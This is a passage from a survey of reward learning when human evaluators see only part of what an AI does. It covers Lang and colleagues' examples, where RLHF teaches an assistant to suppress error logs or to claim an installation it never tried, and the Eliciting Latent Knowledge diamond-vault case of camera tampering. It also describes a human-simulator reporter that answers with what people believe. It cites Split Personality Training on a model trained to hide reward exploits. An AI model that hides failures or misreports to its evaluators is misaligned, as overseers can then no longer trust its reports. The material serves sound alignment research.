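With r at 1, the threshold is 5/6. An evaluator who is 80% sure that the short log hides a failure will still reward the assistant for hiding it, because the remaining 20% chance that the assistant simply stopped makes the short log look slightly better than a visible failure. With r at 5, the threshold falls to 1/2. The probability p that CUDA installs doesn't affect the threshold, because the two methods differ only when the installation fails.

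If p is above one third, trying CUDA is worthwhile and the best policy uses normal logging. When p and h are 0.5 and r is 1, normal logging has an average return of 3.5, and the evaluator estimates it correctly. Suppression has a true average return of 3 but appears to the evaluator to have 4.5, so RLHF selects it, which is a case of deceptive inflation. The evaluator overrates suppression by 1.5, which is more than the 0.5 by which it is actually worse.

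Above the threshold, RLHF selects normal logging, but suspicion causes a different problem when CUDA is unlikely to install. When p is below one third, the assistant should stop after installing the driver, but a suspicious evaluator mistakes the honest short log for a cover-up. With p at 0.1, h at 0.9 and r at 1, stopping has a true return of 1, but the evaluator estimates it at −4.4. Trying CUDA with normal logging has a true and estimated return of −2.5, so RLHF selects the attempt. The assistant gives up 3.5 of true return to prove that it hid nothing, which is overjustification. As long as CUDA has any chance of installing, no level of suspicion makes RLHF select stopping in this example, because a suppressed attempt always looks better. It either leaves the same short log or visibly succeeds.

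In a second example, the assistant installs Python and then NumPy, a library for numerical work. Normal logging reports only errors, so a successful installation leaves no message. A verbose setting prints a long report that the evaluator would rather not read. Leaving aside the value of Python itself, a successful NumPy installation is worth 5, a failed one is worth −1, and the report subtracts r. Let d be the evaluator's probability that silence means success, and p the probability that the installation succeeds. To the evaluator, stopping after Python then has an expected value of 5d, while a verbose attempt has an expected value of p(5 − r) − (1 − p).

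When p is 0.5 and r is 1, the verbose attempt appears to be worth 1.5, and the learned behaviour switches at d = 0.3. If d is higher, meaning the evaluator is more trusting, the assistant learns to stop after Python and take credit for an installation it never tried. If d is lower, it learns to print the report. The best policy in both cases is a quiet attempt, which is worth 2. Stopping after Python when d is 0.9 counts as both failures, because evaluators overrate the assistant and no longer underrate quiet successes.

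Lang and colleagues checked these thresholds by training standard reward models on a simulated evaluator's choices, varying the penalties and beliefs while keeping p at 0.5. In the CUDA example, the behaviour switched exactly where the formula predicts. The NumPy results matched the prediction in all but four settings.

### What choices determine when the learner knows B

If the learner knows B, β and what the evaluator observed, it can interpret each choice as a comparison of expected returns. With unlimited choices, it can determine B·G up to a constant, but it still has to infer G from B·G.

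Lang and colleagues prove that another return function, G̃, predicts exactly the same choices if and only if

G̃ = G + G′ + c

where c is a constant and G′ belongs to the set ker B ∩ im Γ. They call this set the ambiguity.

The first part, the kernel of B (ker B), contains every change to the returns that leaves all of the evaluator's expectations the same. For example, a change might raise the return of one outcome and lower the return of another that looks identical, so that the two changes cancel out under the evaluator's belief.

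The second part, im Γ, is the image of Γ, the operation that adds up the rewards of the states in a sequence to get its return. It contains every return function that rewards for states could produce. A change to the return function G belongs to the ambiguity if it doesn't affect the evaluator's expectations and is in im Γ. If only the zero change meets both conditions, the evaluator's choices determine G up to a constant, and the learner can find the best policy.

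A single-step task shows how bad the ambiguity can be. An installation has three possible outcomes, and the evaluator sees only whether the log indicates success. When it does, the evaluator considers clean success and success with hidden errors equally likely.

| Outcome | What the evaluator sees | Returns if the evaluator dislikes hidden errors | Returns if the evaluator likes hidden errors |
|---|---|---|---|
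| Not attempted | No attempt | 0 | 0 |
| Clean success | Success | 4 | 2 |
| Success with hidden errors | Success | 2 | 4 |

A report of success has an expected return of 3 in both columns. With β at 1, either evaluator will prefer it to "no attempt" 95% of the time, so the learner can't tell which evaluator it has, however many of these choices it sees. Yet the learner should aim for clean success with one evaluator and for hidden errors with the other.

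The two columns differ by 0, 2 and −2. The 2 and the −2 average to zero under the evaluator's belief, so the difference lies in ker B. Since each outcome has its own reward, im Γ contains every possible return function here.

A wrong guess lowers the return by 2 in this example, but the loss could be arbitrarily large with the same feedback. Returns of 0, 103 and −97 also give an expected return of 3, and a learner that aimed for hidden errors with that evaluator would lose 200.

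The CUDA example contains the same kind of ambiguity. A successful installation looks the same whether or not the assistant suppressed error messages, so the evaluator's choices determine only the average value of the two kinds of success, weighted by how likely the evaluator thinks each one is. A reward function that greatly overvalues success with suppressed errors fits the feedback perfectly and leads the assistant to suppress errors. Lang and colleagues also construct a case in which some return functions that fit the feedback lead to worse policies than ordinary RLHF would, so knowing the evaluator's beliefs doesn't guarantee an improvement.

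The NumPy example has no ambiguity, even though a quiet success looks the same as stopping after Python. The evaluator can identify the other histories, including one where the assistant does nothing and one where it tries NumPy without Python and fails. Comparing these two shows that a failure lowers the return by 1. The evaluator can also recognise a NumPy failure after Python has installed. Adding 1 to the return of that history gives the value of Python alone, and the value of a quiet success then follows from the expected return of the short log and the known d.

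This works because the theory attaches rewards to states, so a failure lowers the total reward by the same amount in both histories. If the evaluator minded a failure more after a good start, the calculation would give a wrong answer. The restriction to im Γ can add information that the evaluator's view lacks, but only if the restriction is true.

Noise is less harmful than a blocked view. Suppose two outcomes are worth 4 and 2, and the evaluator sees them noisily. Whichever outcome occurs, the evaluator gives it a probability of 0.8 and the other 0.2. They therefore expect values of 3.6 and 2.4, a difference of 1.2. A learner that knows B can divide this by 0.6 (0.8 − 0.2) to recover the true difference of 2.

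Lang and colleagues prove a general version for evaluators who reason by Bayes' rule and consider every sequence possible. The result also depends on the structure of the noise. If one outcome produces observations in proportions exactly halfway between those of two others, the choices can't determine all three values.

### Simulations with a learner that knows B

Lang and colleagues tested the idea on the CUDA and NumPy examples. A synthetic evaluator with a known B supplied exact choice probabilities for 28 pairs of sequences. A reward model with one adjustable number per state learned to reproduce these probabilities by logistic regression over 113,400 updates. They then produced the behaviour using value iteration, a standard method for calculating the best policy for a reward function.

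The ordinary learner assumed the evaluator saw everything. The belief-aware learner used the same training objective with B built into the predicted choices. The penalty r was 1 throughout, and all ten training runs gave the same policy.

| Task | Evaluator's belief | Ordinary learner | Belief-aware learner | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA, p = 0.5 | h = 0.5 | Suppresses errors | Suppresses errors | Normal logging |
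| CUDA, p = 0.1 | h = 0.9 | Tries with normal logging | Stops after driver | Stops after driver |
| NumPy, p = 0.5 | d = 0.9 | Stops after Python | Tries quietly | Tries quietly |
| NumPy, p = 0.5 | d = 0.1 | Tries with verbose report | Tries quietly | Tries quietly |

The ordinary learner failed in all four cases, and the belief-aware learner found the best policy in three of them. The theorem predicts only two of those successes, the ones in the NumPy cases. Lang and colleagues attribute the third, in the CUDA case with p at 0.1, to luck, because the ambiguity remained and the learner could just as well have settled on a bad reward function, as it did in the other CUDA case.

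These runs confirm the algebra under ideal conditions. The evaluator obeyed the choice formula, and the learner had the true B and exact probabilities instead of a limited number of noisy answers. The runs don't show whether anyone could obtain a good enough B for a real person.

### When the learner's B is slightly wrong

Lang and colleagues do have a result for a learner whose belief matrix is close to the right one. It applies only if the true B leaves no ambiguity. The learner uses B + Δ, where the size of the error Δ is at most ρ and ρ is sufficiently small. It then picks the return function whose predicted expected returns come closest to the evaluator's. The theorem bounds the error in this function:

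‖G̃ − G‖ ≤ ρ × ‖G‖ × Q

Here ‖G‖ measures the overall size of the returns, and Q is a number that depends on B and im Γ. Halving the error in the belief matrix halves the bound. The same bound limits how far the learner can misjudge the average return of any policy, so a small enough error in B leads to only small errors in the learner's estimates of these averages.

The closer B comes to leaving an ambiguity, the larger Q gets and the smaller the permitted error ρ. In the blurred view, where the evaluator's true probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2, a learner that assumes 0.84 and 0.16 infers a difference of about 1.76 instead of 2, a mild error. If the evaluator can barely tell the outcomes apart and the true probabilities are 0.51 and 0.49, a learner that assumes 0.49 and 0.51 gets the sign wrong and concludes that the worse outcome is better by 2. The theorem doesn't cover an error this large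 for such a B.

The bound is also loose. For the mild error, the formula guarantees only that ‖G̃ − G‖ is below about 34, while the actual value is about 0.17. So the theorem shows that belief modelling doesn't fail at the slightest mistake, but engineers can't use it to set a practical margin of error.

*Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) traces a similar chain of errors. An inexact model of how the world behaves leads to wrong beliefs about its hidden state. These beliefs distort the description of each recording, which in turn affects the learned reward. The analysis assumes the reward is a weighted sum of given features.

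### Who could write down B?

The belief matrix for the CUDA example has five rows and eight columns. But a world described by twenty yes-or-no facts has about a million states, and there are about 10^60 possible sequences of ten such states, so nobody holds a probability for each one. Lang and colleagues agree, and suggest that practical work should treat people as forming expectations about the features of a situation that matter to them.

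*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) develops this suggestion. Each sequence has a list of feature strengths, and its return is the sum of these strengths, each multiplied by how much the evaluator likes that feature. The evaluator judges the sequence with the same sum, but uses the strengths they believe it has. The original theory is a special case in which each step of the world counts as a feature. The new version also covers people who see everything but misjudge it, such as someone who reads a whole mathematical proof and can't tell whether it is correct.

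With features, two numbers are enough to value all three installation outcomes. Suppose an installed program is worth 4 and hidden errors are worth −2. After a report of success, the evaluator is sure of the installation and gives hidden errors a strength of 0.5, so the expected return is 3. Values of 2 and 2 would also give 3, so the ambiguity remains. But the learner could now show the evaluator another task in which the suppressed errors are plain to see, learn from the evaluator's choices what hidden errors are worth, and apply that value to the first task.

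Lang and Forré prove that the ambiguity disappears if the evaluator's beliefs across all the observations can be scaled and added to give every combination of features that occurs. They also describe belief models that need not be exact.

B also varies from person to person. Lang and colleagues acknowledge this and mention two ways to find a person's B, though they tried neither. An engineer could assume that the evaluator is rational and specify how the evaluator expects the agent to behave, which requires a lot of information about each person, or could train a model to predict the evaluator's beliefs. Suppose CUDA installs half of the time. An evaluator who expects 30% of assistants to stop after the driver and 10% to suppress errors gives the short log a suspicion of 0.05 / 0.35, or about 0.14. One who expects 10% to stop and 60% to suppress errors gives it 0.30 / 0.40, or 0.75.

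Differences between evaluators' beliefs can help the learner infer what they value, if it knows those differences. In the three-outcome example, suppose a second evaluator with the same wishes gives clean success a probability of 0.75 after the report of success. If the returns are 0, 4 and 2, this evaluator expects 3.5, while the first expects 3. Only one pair of values for the two kinds of success fits both numbers. A learner that pools the evaluators' choices under a single average belief loses this information. The calculation assumes that both evaluators want the same thing, and Lang and colleagues' theory has only one evaluator.

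The evaluator's beliefs can also change during training. If an assistant learns to suppress errors every time, an evaluator who notices the pattern will treat every short log as a hidden failure. Suspicion then rises to 1, and suppression no longer looks good. Lang and colleagues assume that the evaluator's beliefs stay fixed, so their theory describes evaluators who don't notice the pattern.

A learner can't simply estimate B from the same choices, because there are more unknowns than facts to fit them to. For a person who chooses between two actions in each of ten states, the formula in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives 211 unknowns describing rewards, beliefs and patience, but the person's behaviour provides only ten choice probabilities.

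Other researchers try to avoid modelling beliefs. *RLHS* (2025) attributes the problem to any serious uncertainty the evaluator has, including about the future, and proposes that people judge outcomes in hindsight. This would help when an installation visibly fails the next day, but less when nobody ever discovers the error.

Li and colleagues object that belief modelling needs someone to specify the possible beliefs by hand, which doesn't work for open-ended tasks in ordinary language. They instead train a second model to read the full record of what an agent did and point out deception, and a separate verifier checks its claims. In role-playing tasks with small language models as agents, this reduced deception by 26.0% more than the best of the other training and monitoring methods they tested. The approach needs a complete record that some system can read, so it can't help with events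 that nobody recorded.

Lang and colleagues mention two further alternatives. Developers could combine many easily collected judgements based on a partial view with a few based on a full view, which are harder to collect. In the three-outcome example, a few choices by someone who had seen the hidden errors would settle which column is right. Evaluators could also question the agent about what happened. They would then not need to specify B, but they would need a way to find out what the agent believes and translate it from the agent's ontology into their own.

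## Translating between the learner's concepts and the teacher's

A robot and its owner may describe the same room using different concepts. The owner thinks about cups, dust and breakages. The robot's state might be a list of a million pixel brightnesses or, in a detailed physical simulation, the positions of molecules, and neither has an entry for "cup". Cederborg and Oudeyer's fourth step assumed a shared ontology, so the learner could always represent the teacher's world model as a state, even when that model was wrong. Without that assumption, "the cup is fine" fits an enormous number of pixel lists instead of a single state. For others, such as images of a glued-together cup, the owner may never have decided whether the description applies.

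Similarity in one set of concepts is also a poor guide to similarity in the other. Switching on a lamp changes nearly every pixel but doesn't matter to the owner, while a crack in a cup matters even though it changes only a few dozen. A photograph of a cup, held close to the camera, can produce the same pixels as the cup itself, so a learner that attaches rewards to pixels can't represent that the owner wants the cup and not the photograph.

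To interpret a button press, the learner now has to translate what the teacher believed into the teacher's concepts. It also has to translate what really happened into those concepts so that it can act on what it has learned.

### Wishes about things nobody observes

Wentworth's *The Pointers Problem* argues that the learner can't avoid translating by working only with what the teacher sees, because people's values depend on the latent variables of their own world models. These are things in the model that nobody observes directly but that explain the observations. For example, we see a friend's smile and infer that the friend is happy, and it's the happiness we care about.

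Wentworth imagines an AI that shows someone pictures from different possible worlds and asks for a ranking. In one world, a genocide is taking place in a remote country. The person probably won't notice it in the pictures and will rank that world about equal to one without the genocide, despite strongly preferring the latter. A better camera would help in this case, but the pictures would still only be evidence about the things the person values. *the pointers problem distilled*, a short restatement, adds that people also care about things no data could contain, such as someone else's inner experience. An AI that relies on feedback alone will optimise people's estimates of the things they value, rather than the things themselves.

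The translation can fail in several ways. A variable in the person's model may have no counterpart in the learner's, such as the happiness of a household ghost that the owner wants to please. The person may never have worked out the variable's value, or the available evidence may not be enough to determine it. The person's model may also predict poorly.

### A belief model in four parts

The feature-based theory of Lang and Forré handles the two translations with two functions. λ(s, f) is the actual strength of feature f, one of the evaluator's own concepts, in a sequence of states s, and ε(o, f) is the strength the evaluator believes it has after the observation o. If R(f) is how much the evaluator likes the feature, the true return G and the evaluator's score F are:

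G(s) = sum over f of λ(s, f) × R(f)

F(o) = sum over f of ε(o, f) × R(f)

A belief model consists of the list of features, the function λ, the function ε, and the set of values R may take. That set lets engineers build in prior knowledge, such as that the evaluator likes two features equally. In the basic theory, the learner knows all four parts and every score F(o), so only R is unknown. The main results assume that evaluators report their scores as numbers, and an appendix covers choices between options. Lang and Forré call a belief model complete if the scores leave no ambiguity in G.

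The definition doesn't require the features to be sensible. A model could have a single feature called "goodness", with G as its actual strength and F as its believed strength. This model is valid but useless, because writing it down requires knowing G, which is what the learner is trying to find out. Belief modelling only helps if the belief model is easier to find than the evaluator's values, and Lang and Forré acknowledge that this is an assumption the mathematics can't establish.

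### One belief model covering another

Nobody has a list of the features a real person uses, so Lang and Forré ask when a different belief model can stand in for the true one. They answer that it can when it covers the true model, meaning that for every permitted R in the true model, the substitute has a permitted R of its own that gives the same returns and the same scores.

Suppose the owner has two concepts, a clean floor and a breakage, and values them at 2 and −4. The robot tracks a clean floor, a broken mug and a broken glass, but has no general concept of breakage.

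| What the owner sees | Owner's beliefs (clean, breakage) | The same beliefs in the robot's features (clean, mug, glass) | Owner's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A clean floor, with the corner behind the sofa out of sight | (1, 0.1) | (1, 0.05, 0.05) | 1.6 |
| A clean floor and a mug breaking | (1, 1) | (1, 1, 0) | −2 |
| A clean floor and a glass breaking | (1, 1) | (1, 0, 1) | −2 |

Adding the robot's numbers for mug and glass gives the owner's number for breakage in every row. The same sum works for what actually happens. A mug that breaks unseen behind the sofa is (1, 1, 0) for the robot and (1, 1) in the owner's terms. Lang and Forré call a conversion that only multiplies by constants and adds a linear ontology translation. They prove that covering holds if one such translation works for both the actual and the believed features and the covering model's values are unrestricted. If the owner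 values a clean floor at a and a breakage at b, the robot can value a clean floor at a, a broken mug at b and a broken glass at b.

Now suppose the owner has scored only the situations in the first two rows. A learner that knew the owner's concepts would solve a + 0.1b = 1.6 and a + b = −2, and get the correct values, a = 2 and b = −4. It would then infer that a mug breaking behind the sofa has a true return of −2, although the owner scored that view at 1.6.

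The robot has three unknown values and only two equations. The correct values, 2, −4 and −4, fit both scores, but so do 1, −3 and 15, since 1 − 0.15 + 0.75 = 1.6 and 1 − 3 = −2. A robot that settled on the second set would try to break glasses. The drawback of covering is that the covering model's ambiguity always includes the true model's, and may be larger.

More feedback can remove the extra ambiguity. Once the owner has also scored a breaking glass, only the values 2, −4 and −4 fit. Prior knowledge can also remove it. If engineers know that the owner doesn't distinguish between mugs and glasses, they can require the two values to be equal, so that two scores are enough. Lang and Forré prove that whenever a covering model is complete, any permitted values that reproduce the scores also give the correct return for every sequence. The robot can therefore learn what the owner wants without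 acquiring the owner's concept of a breakage.

The robot can easily violate the requirement that the translation also work for beliefs. Suppose a mug did break behind the sofa, and the robot fills in the first row with what it knows, (1, 1, 0), instead of what the owner believes. The first two rows now have identical features but scores of 1.6 and −2. No values can fit both scores, and the best compromise predicts −0.2 for each. The robot therefore interprets the feedback less accurately when it uses its own, better information about the room.

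In Lang and Forré's example, a robot hand and a button are on a two-by-two grid. The evaluator wants the hand to press the button but watches from below, so can't tell the upper squares from the lower ones. The evaluator also doesn't care how the scene is oriented, which reduces the sixteen arrangements of hand and button to three: same square, neighbouring squares and diagonal squares. A model that distinguishes all sixteen arrangements covers the evaluator's model, and has no ambiguity, if it gives equal value to arrangements that are rotations or reflections of each other. Without that requirement, the model would be ambiguous, because a value of 1 for pressing in one arrangement and −1 for pressing in its mirror image would cancel out in every score.

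### A covering model made from a neural network

In the household example, someone chose the robot's three features by hand. For realistic tasks, Lang and Forré suggest taking the features from a foundation model, a large neural network trained on broad data, such as those behind chatbots. The features would be the network's activations, the long lists of internal numbers it computes when it processes a text or a video recording.

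Engineers would show the network what the evaluator saw and fit a weighted sum of its activations to the evaluator's scores. They would then show the network the full record of what happened and apply the same weights to get the true return. An agent could train on those returns in the usual way. The matrices in the theory would be enormous, but engineers would not have to write them out, because they would only need to run the network on particular observations and records.

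The proofs apply only if a linear translation from the network's activations to the person's concepts exists, although nobody has to find it. Lang and Forré support this assumption with research on sparse autoencoders, which extract recognisable features from a network's activations by a linear map. Many concepts do seem to correspond to directions in a network's activations, but the theorem needs the much stronger assumption that the translation is exact for every feature the person cares about. The network also has to be very capable. If the person cares whether a proof of the Riemann hypothesis is correct, the activations must contain the answer, which an ordinary network can't compute.

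The same translation has to give the person's beliefs when the network reads only what the person saw. Lang and Forré call this the most speculative part of their proposal, because a capable network may notice things the person missed. They offer three ways of giving the network the person's blind spots:

- Researchers could start with tasks where the missing information is simply absent from the observation, so that superhuman ability doesn't help. They could then use the same network for both views.
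- They could prompt the network to think about the input as a typical human evaluator would, or train it further to do so.
- They could use an earlier version of the network, saved partway through training, in the hope that it misses what people miss.

A prompt may change what a network writes without changing its activations in the right way. There is some evidence for this: researchers can sometimes predict from a network's activations that a statement is false even when the network's output asserts it. But after another network was trained to predict people's behaviour in experiments, its activations helped predict human brain activity on the same tasks. Neither result settles whether a prompted network's activations would contain an evaluator's mistakes. An old training checkpoint could also easily have different weaknesses from the evaluator's.

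The remaining condition is that evaluators' beliefs vary enough for them to notice each possible bad feature at least some of the time. Lang and Forré give the example of someone who judges computer code and never detects a security vulnerability. A return function that rewards vulnerabilities would fit all of that person's scores. This ambiguity disappears if the person detects a vulnerability in just one other piece of code, even though they still miss the first one.

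The guarantee also weakens when people make choices instead of giving scores, because choices determine the scores only up to an added constant. This is harmless if the features' total strength is the same for every observation and every sequence, but a network's activations don't normally add up to a fixed total. How much this would matter in practice is unknown.

Lang and Forré ran no experiments, on people or on networks, and describe the proposal as preliminary. Its simplest version would be easy to try, though. When information is absent from the evaluator's view, the method is ordinary RLHF, except that while the reward model learns from the feedback, it is given what the evaluator saw instead of the full record. In the CUDA example from Lang and colleagues, the reward model would learn from the logs alone and be given the full record only when scoring the agent. This at least avoids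 teaching it that the evaluator approved of a suppressed error. Whether it would score the suppressed error as bad depends on how well it generalises from the visible ones.

### Eliciting latent knowledge

Lang and Forré need a translation to exist, whereas Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, want one that people can use to ask a machine what happened. *ARC's first technical report*, from their organisation, the Alignment Research Center, describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

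"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes a hypothetical network, the predictor, that forecasts what cameras and other sensors will show after a series of actions. A planning program searches for actions whose forecast looks good to people. In the standard example, the system guards a diamond in a vault. Some plans keep the diamond safe, while others let a thief take it but tamper with the camera so that the picture still shows a diamond on its pedestal. To forecast that picture, the predictor may have to represent the tampering internally. If so, information about the tampering is somewhere in its activations but not in the forecast that people see.

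A second network, the reporter, reads the predictor's activations and answers questions in ordinary language. People train it with questions they can answer confidently from the camera picture. Two different kinds of reporter would do well in this training. One, the direct translator, finds the relevant fact in the predictor's activations and puts it into human terms. The other, the human simulator, works out what a person would conclude from the camera picture and reports that.

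| What happens in the vault | What the camera shows | Human simulator: "Is the diamond still there?" | Direct translator: "Is the diamond still there?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays | Diamond on pedestal | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it openly | Empty pedestal | No | No |
| A thief takes it after tampering with the camera | Diamond on pedestal | Yes | No |

If the training questions come only from situations like the first two, the reporters give identical answers, and no amount of such data can distinguish them. *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI*, an essay for general readers, points out that the choice between them could then be roughly random. If the training data include situations like the third, labelled with a human's mistaken "yes", the data favour the human simulator.

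The human simulator is a good model of the teacher's perspective, which is what a learner needs to interpret feedback. When an owner approves of a sweep during which a mug broke behind the sofa, the learner should attach the approval to what the owner believed (ε in Lang and Forré's notation), which is that the floor was clean and probably nothing had broken. But if the owner then asks whether anything broke, the learner should answer from the actual features (λ), because repeating the owner's own beliefs would tell them nothing new.

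The learner fails if it uses either function in place of the other. If it interprets the feedback using λ, it treats the owner's approval as approval of the broken mug, which is the mistake in ordinary RLHF. If it interprets the feedback correctly but scores its plans with ε, it gives the hidden breakage 1.6 instead of −2 and again prefers whatever looks good from the armchair.

Perspective-taking could even make dishonest reporting more likely. A learner with a good model of the teacher's beliefs already has most of what a human simulator requires. If training tends to find whichever reporter is easiest to build from what the learner already has, the belief model makes it more likely to find the human simulator. This is not a reason to avoid using belief models to interpret feedback, but engineers have to control where the learner uses them.

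### Trying to rule out the human simulator

The Alignment Research Center invited people to propose training methods that would produce the direct translator. According to *ELK prize results*, it received 197 proposals and gave 32 of them prizes of $5,000 to $20,000. The winning proposals dealt with the counterexamples the organisers had already listed, and the organisers then described new ones.

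Some proposals try to detect the human simulator by its similarity to a model of the human. A human simulator has to contain a description of how people draw conclusions, so it should be easy to convert into a program that predicts other human behaviour, such as how unsure people are. Training could penalise any reporter that is easy to convert in this way. The organisers' counterexample is a human simulator whose workings are scrambled, so that the description is still present but hard to reuse. If simulating a human is much simpler than translating, a scrambled simulator could still be simpler than a direct translator.

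Another idea is to reward answers during training that vary with the predictor's activations, because the direct translator's answers change when the world changes while the picture stays the same. But a bad reporter can also produce varying answers by using the activations as a source of random numbers to pick one of the situations that a human would consider possible.

Sam Marks proposed that the reporter's answers should change gradually when the world changes gradually. Suppose a series of thieves each put up a screen showing a film of the diamond, each faster than the last, until one finishes between two camera frames. For the direct translator, that theft is nearly the same as the one before it. The human simulator reports a missing diamond for every earlier theft and then abruptly reports a safe one. It is difficult to measure what counts as a small change, though. If the predictor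 stores its knowledge as something like sentences, inserting the word "not" barely changes its activations but greatly changes the world they describe.

Several people suggested penalising reporters that read too many of the predictor's activations, because the human simulator needs the whole observation, while the direct translator may need only a few facts behind it. But the human's conclusion sometimes depends on fewer activations than the truth does, and the penalty would then favour the dishonest reporter.

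These arguments concern the worst case. Each counterexample describes a predictor or reporter that could exist and would defeat the method, though the organisers say that some counterexamples require further pessimistic assumptions. Together, the counterexamples show that none of the methods is guaranteed to work. How often ordinary training produces a human simulator is a separate, empirical question.

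### Theory and experiments since 2025

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) states two of the arguments as theorems. It uses the term "evaluation simulator" because the evaluator could be a program instead of a person. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that the agent can learn to predict, every agent that is "robustly capable" at the training objective is an evaluation simulator, because the objective rewards agreeing with the evaluator even when the evaluator is wrong. With 1,000 training questions and 20 predictable mistakes, an honest agent can match at most 980 of the evaluator's answers, while a simulator can match all of them.

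The other theorem covers an evaluator who makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere. Training may then produce the simulator, provided the method doesn't favour one agent over another that does equally well on the training data. This conclusion is weaker than the title suggests, because real training methods do favour some equally good solutions over others, usually the simpler ones, and the theorem doesn't establish which agent is simpler. To get an honest agent, developers need either feedback free of predictable mistakes plus a method that happens to favour honesty, or information from outside the evaluator's answers.

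Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) try to supply such information in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* by telling the model about the evaluator. During training, each prompt describes how reliable the feedback is. When the model is in use, the prompt describes an ideal evaluator instead. They hope the model learns how its answers should depend on the evaluator and extends the pattern to one it did not encounter in training.

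In one experiment, a language model judged whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition was right. The simulated evaluator had a suggestibility s between 0.5 and 1.5. For a wrong sum, the basic reward was 1 for rejecting it and s for accepting it. If s is spread evenly over that range, both responses earn 1 on average, so a model that doesn't know s has no reason to reject wrong sums. A model that knows s can learn that rejecting them earns more when s is below 1. At test time, the model was given a label describing an evaluator with no suggestibility.

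The model wrongly accepted the user's answer 47.9% of the time with ordinary training and 21.6% of the time with the labels. With randomly shuffled labels the rate was 47.6%, so the improvement didn't come from the extra text alone. But the results varied a lot between training runs. In six of the nine labelled runs the model learned to use the label, and in the other three it stayed about as agreeable as before.

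In the other experiment, Harris and colleagues trained a model on politically slanted articles, labelled with their slant, and then asked it for unbiased ones. An automated grader judged 64.8% of the responses even-handed, against 49.8% after the same training without labels. The original model, before any of this training, reached 82.0% on the same request, so the labels prevented a little under half of the drop. They treat the figures as showing the direction of the effect rather than its exact size, partly because the grader and the model that wrote the training articles were closely related.

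Both experiments suggest that a model can separate what an evaluator rewards from what a better evaluator would reward, if someone tells it how the evaluators differ. But the addition task is easier than the vault case. Its reward was calculated from the correct sum, and for about half of the suggestibility range it favoured the correct answer. In the vault case, nobody knows that the recording has been tampered with, so nobody can label it accurately.

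*Split Personality Training* (2026) trains an "honest persona" into a language model. A special piece of text activates the persona, which then reports on what the model has been doing. The test used a model deliberately trained to exploit flaws in its reward system and to hide this, and the persona detected the behaviour with 96% accuracy. The flaws were fictional, so an outside observer couldn't have guessed them from general knowledge. This is fairly good evidence that the persona draws on information inside the model. In many cases, the persona also listed the exploits when it was activated in an empty conversation and asked about itself, although it had not been trained to do this.

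*Split Personality Training* acknowledges that some of that accuracy probably comes from shortcuts, since another model wrote the examples the persona learned from. The benchmark also tests only questions with known answers, because researchers planted the behaviour themselves. For a reporter on the vault, the important questions are the ones no human knows the answer to. A persona that had learned to report whatever an expert investigator would conclude could do well on the benchmark and still describe the stolen diamond as safe.

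## Separating false beliefs from preferences

In most of the theory so far, someone tells the learner what the teacher believes, for instance by writing down the belief matrix B. Usually nobody can do this, so the learner has to infer the teacher's beliefs and preferences together from what the teacher does. This is hard because the same action can come from a true belief and one preference, or from a false belief and a different preference.

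Suppose an owner steers a cleaning robot with a two-key remote control and presses "left". The owner may want the robot on the left, or may want it on the right and think the keys are swapped. Suppose also that the four combinations of wish (left or right) and belief about the keys (correct or swapped) each start with a probability of 0.25, and that nine times in ten owners press the key they think will send the robot where they want it. After the press, there is a 0.45 probability that the owner wants left and understands the keys, and a 0.45 probability that the owner wants right and thinks the keys are swapped. The probability that the owner wants the robot on the left is still 0.5, and further presses of "left" don't change it.

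An engineer could assume that 90% of owners know the keys. The first press then raises the probability to 0.82, and further presses raise it toward a limit of 0.9. So even with unlimited data, the learner ends up with the figure the engineer assumed.

### Why the simplest explanation may be wrong

One might hope that the true explanation is usually the simplest one. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argued that simplicity doesn't help here. They described a person by a reward function R and a planner p. The planner turns a reward function into behaviour, and it contains all of the person's mistakes, including false beliefs. The learner observes only the behaviour, p(R). Here are two explanations of an owner who handles cups with care:

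- The owner wants cups whole and does whatever serves that wish best.
- The owner wants cups broken and does whatever serves that wish worst.

A planner p with reward function R predicts the same behaviour on every occasion as the planner −p with reward function −R, where −p treats every reward function as if it were its negative. In symbols, p(R) = (−p)(−R). The second explanation is longer by only two minus signs, so a preference for short explanations barely distinguishes them, although a helpful robot should do opposite things in the two cases.

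Other absurd explanations are simpler still. One is that the owner wants nothing and just behaves this way. Another is that the owner wants only to do, at each moment, exactly what they do. Armstrong and Mindermann measured an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Every explanation has to contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour, and these two contain almost nothing else, so they are about as short as possible. A sensible explanation also has to specify which acts were mistakes and how large the mistakes were. For example, an irrelevant number can influence what people will pay for goods, so a sensible explanation of what they pay would have to include this bias and the fact that it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.

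Armstrong and Mindermann conjectured that sensible explanations are longer, and supported this with qualitative arguments. Program length also depends on the programming language, so they had to assume a language in which steps such as flipping a sign take little code. But the sign-flipped explanation alone is a problem for the learner. More observation doesn't help either, because they already assumed that the learner knows exactly how the person behaves.

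This problem is more severe than the ambiguity in Lang and colleagues' theory, where the evaluator's choices left some returns undetermined even though the learner knew the evaluator's beliefs and how the evaluator chose. When the learner knows neither, any reward function can fit the behaviour if the planner is strange enough.

### What can break the tie

People infer each other's wishes all the time, and their inferences often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann concluded that people must share "normative assumptions" about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. A learner also needs some of these assumptions.

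Their example is a hand of poker. Alice has a full house, which beats anything Bob could hold except four tens, and Bob has been playing very confidently. Alice calls his bet. She may want the money and think Bob has a weaker hand, based on the odds. She may instead want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and think he has the tens because he seems so confident.

We could find out by watching Alice play a hand in which she knows Bob's cards, but only if we assume that she wants the same thing in both hands and acts on it. Similarly, if a camera records where a teacher was looking, the learner has to assume that people generally believe what they plainly see. These assumptions don't follow from behaviour alone, but few people would dispute them. The need for assumptions is therefore less of a problem than it may seem, provided that the data bear directly on what the person believed.

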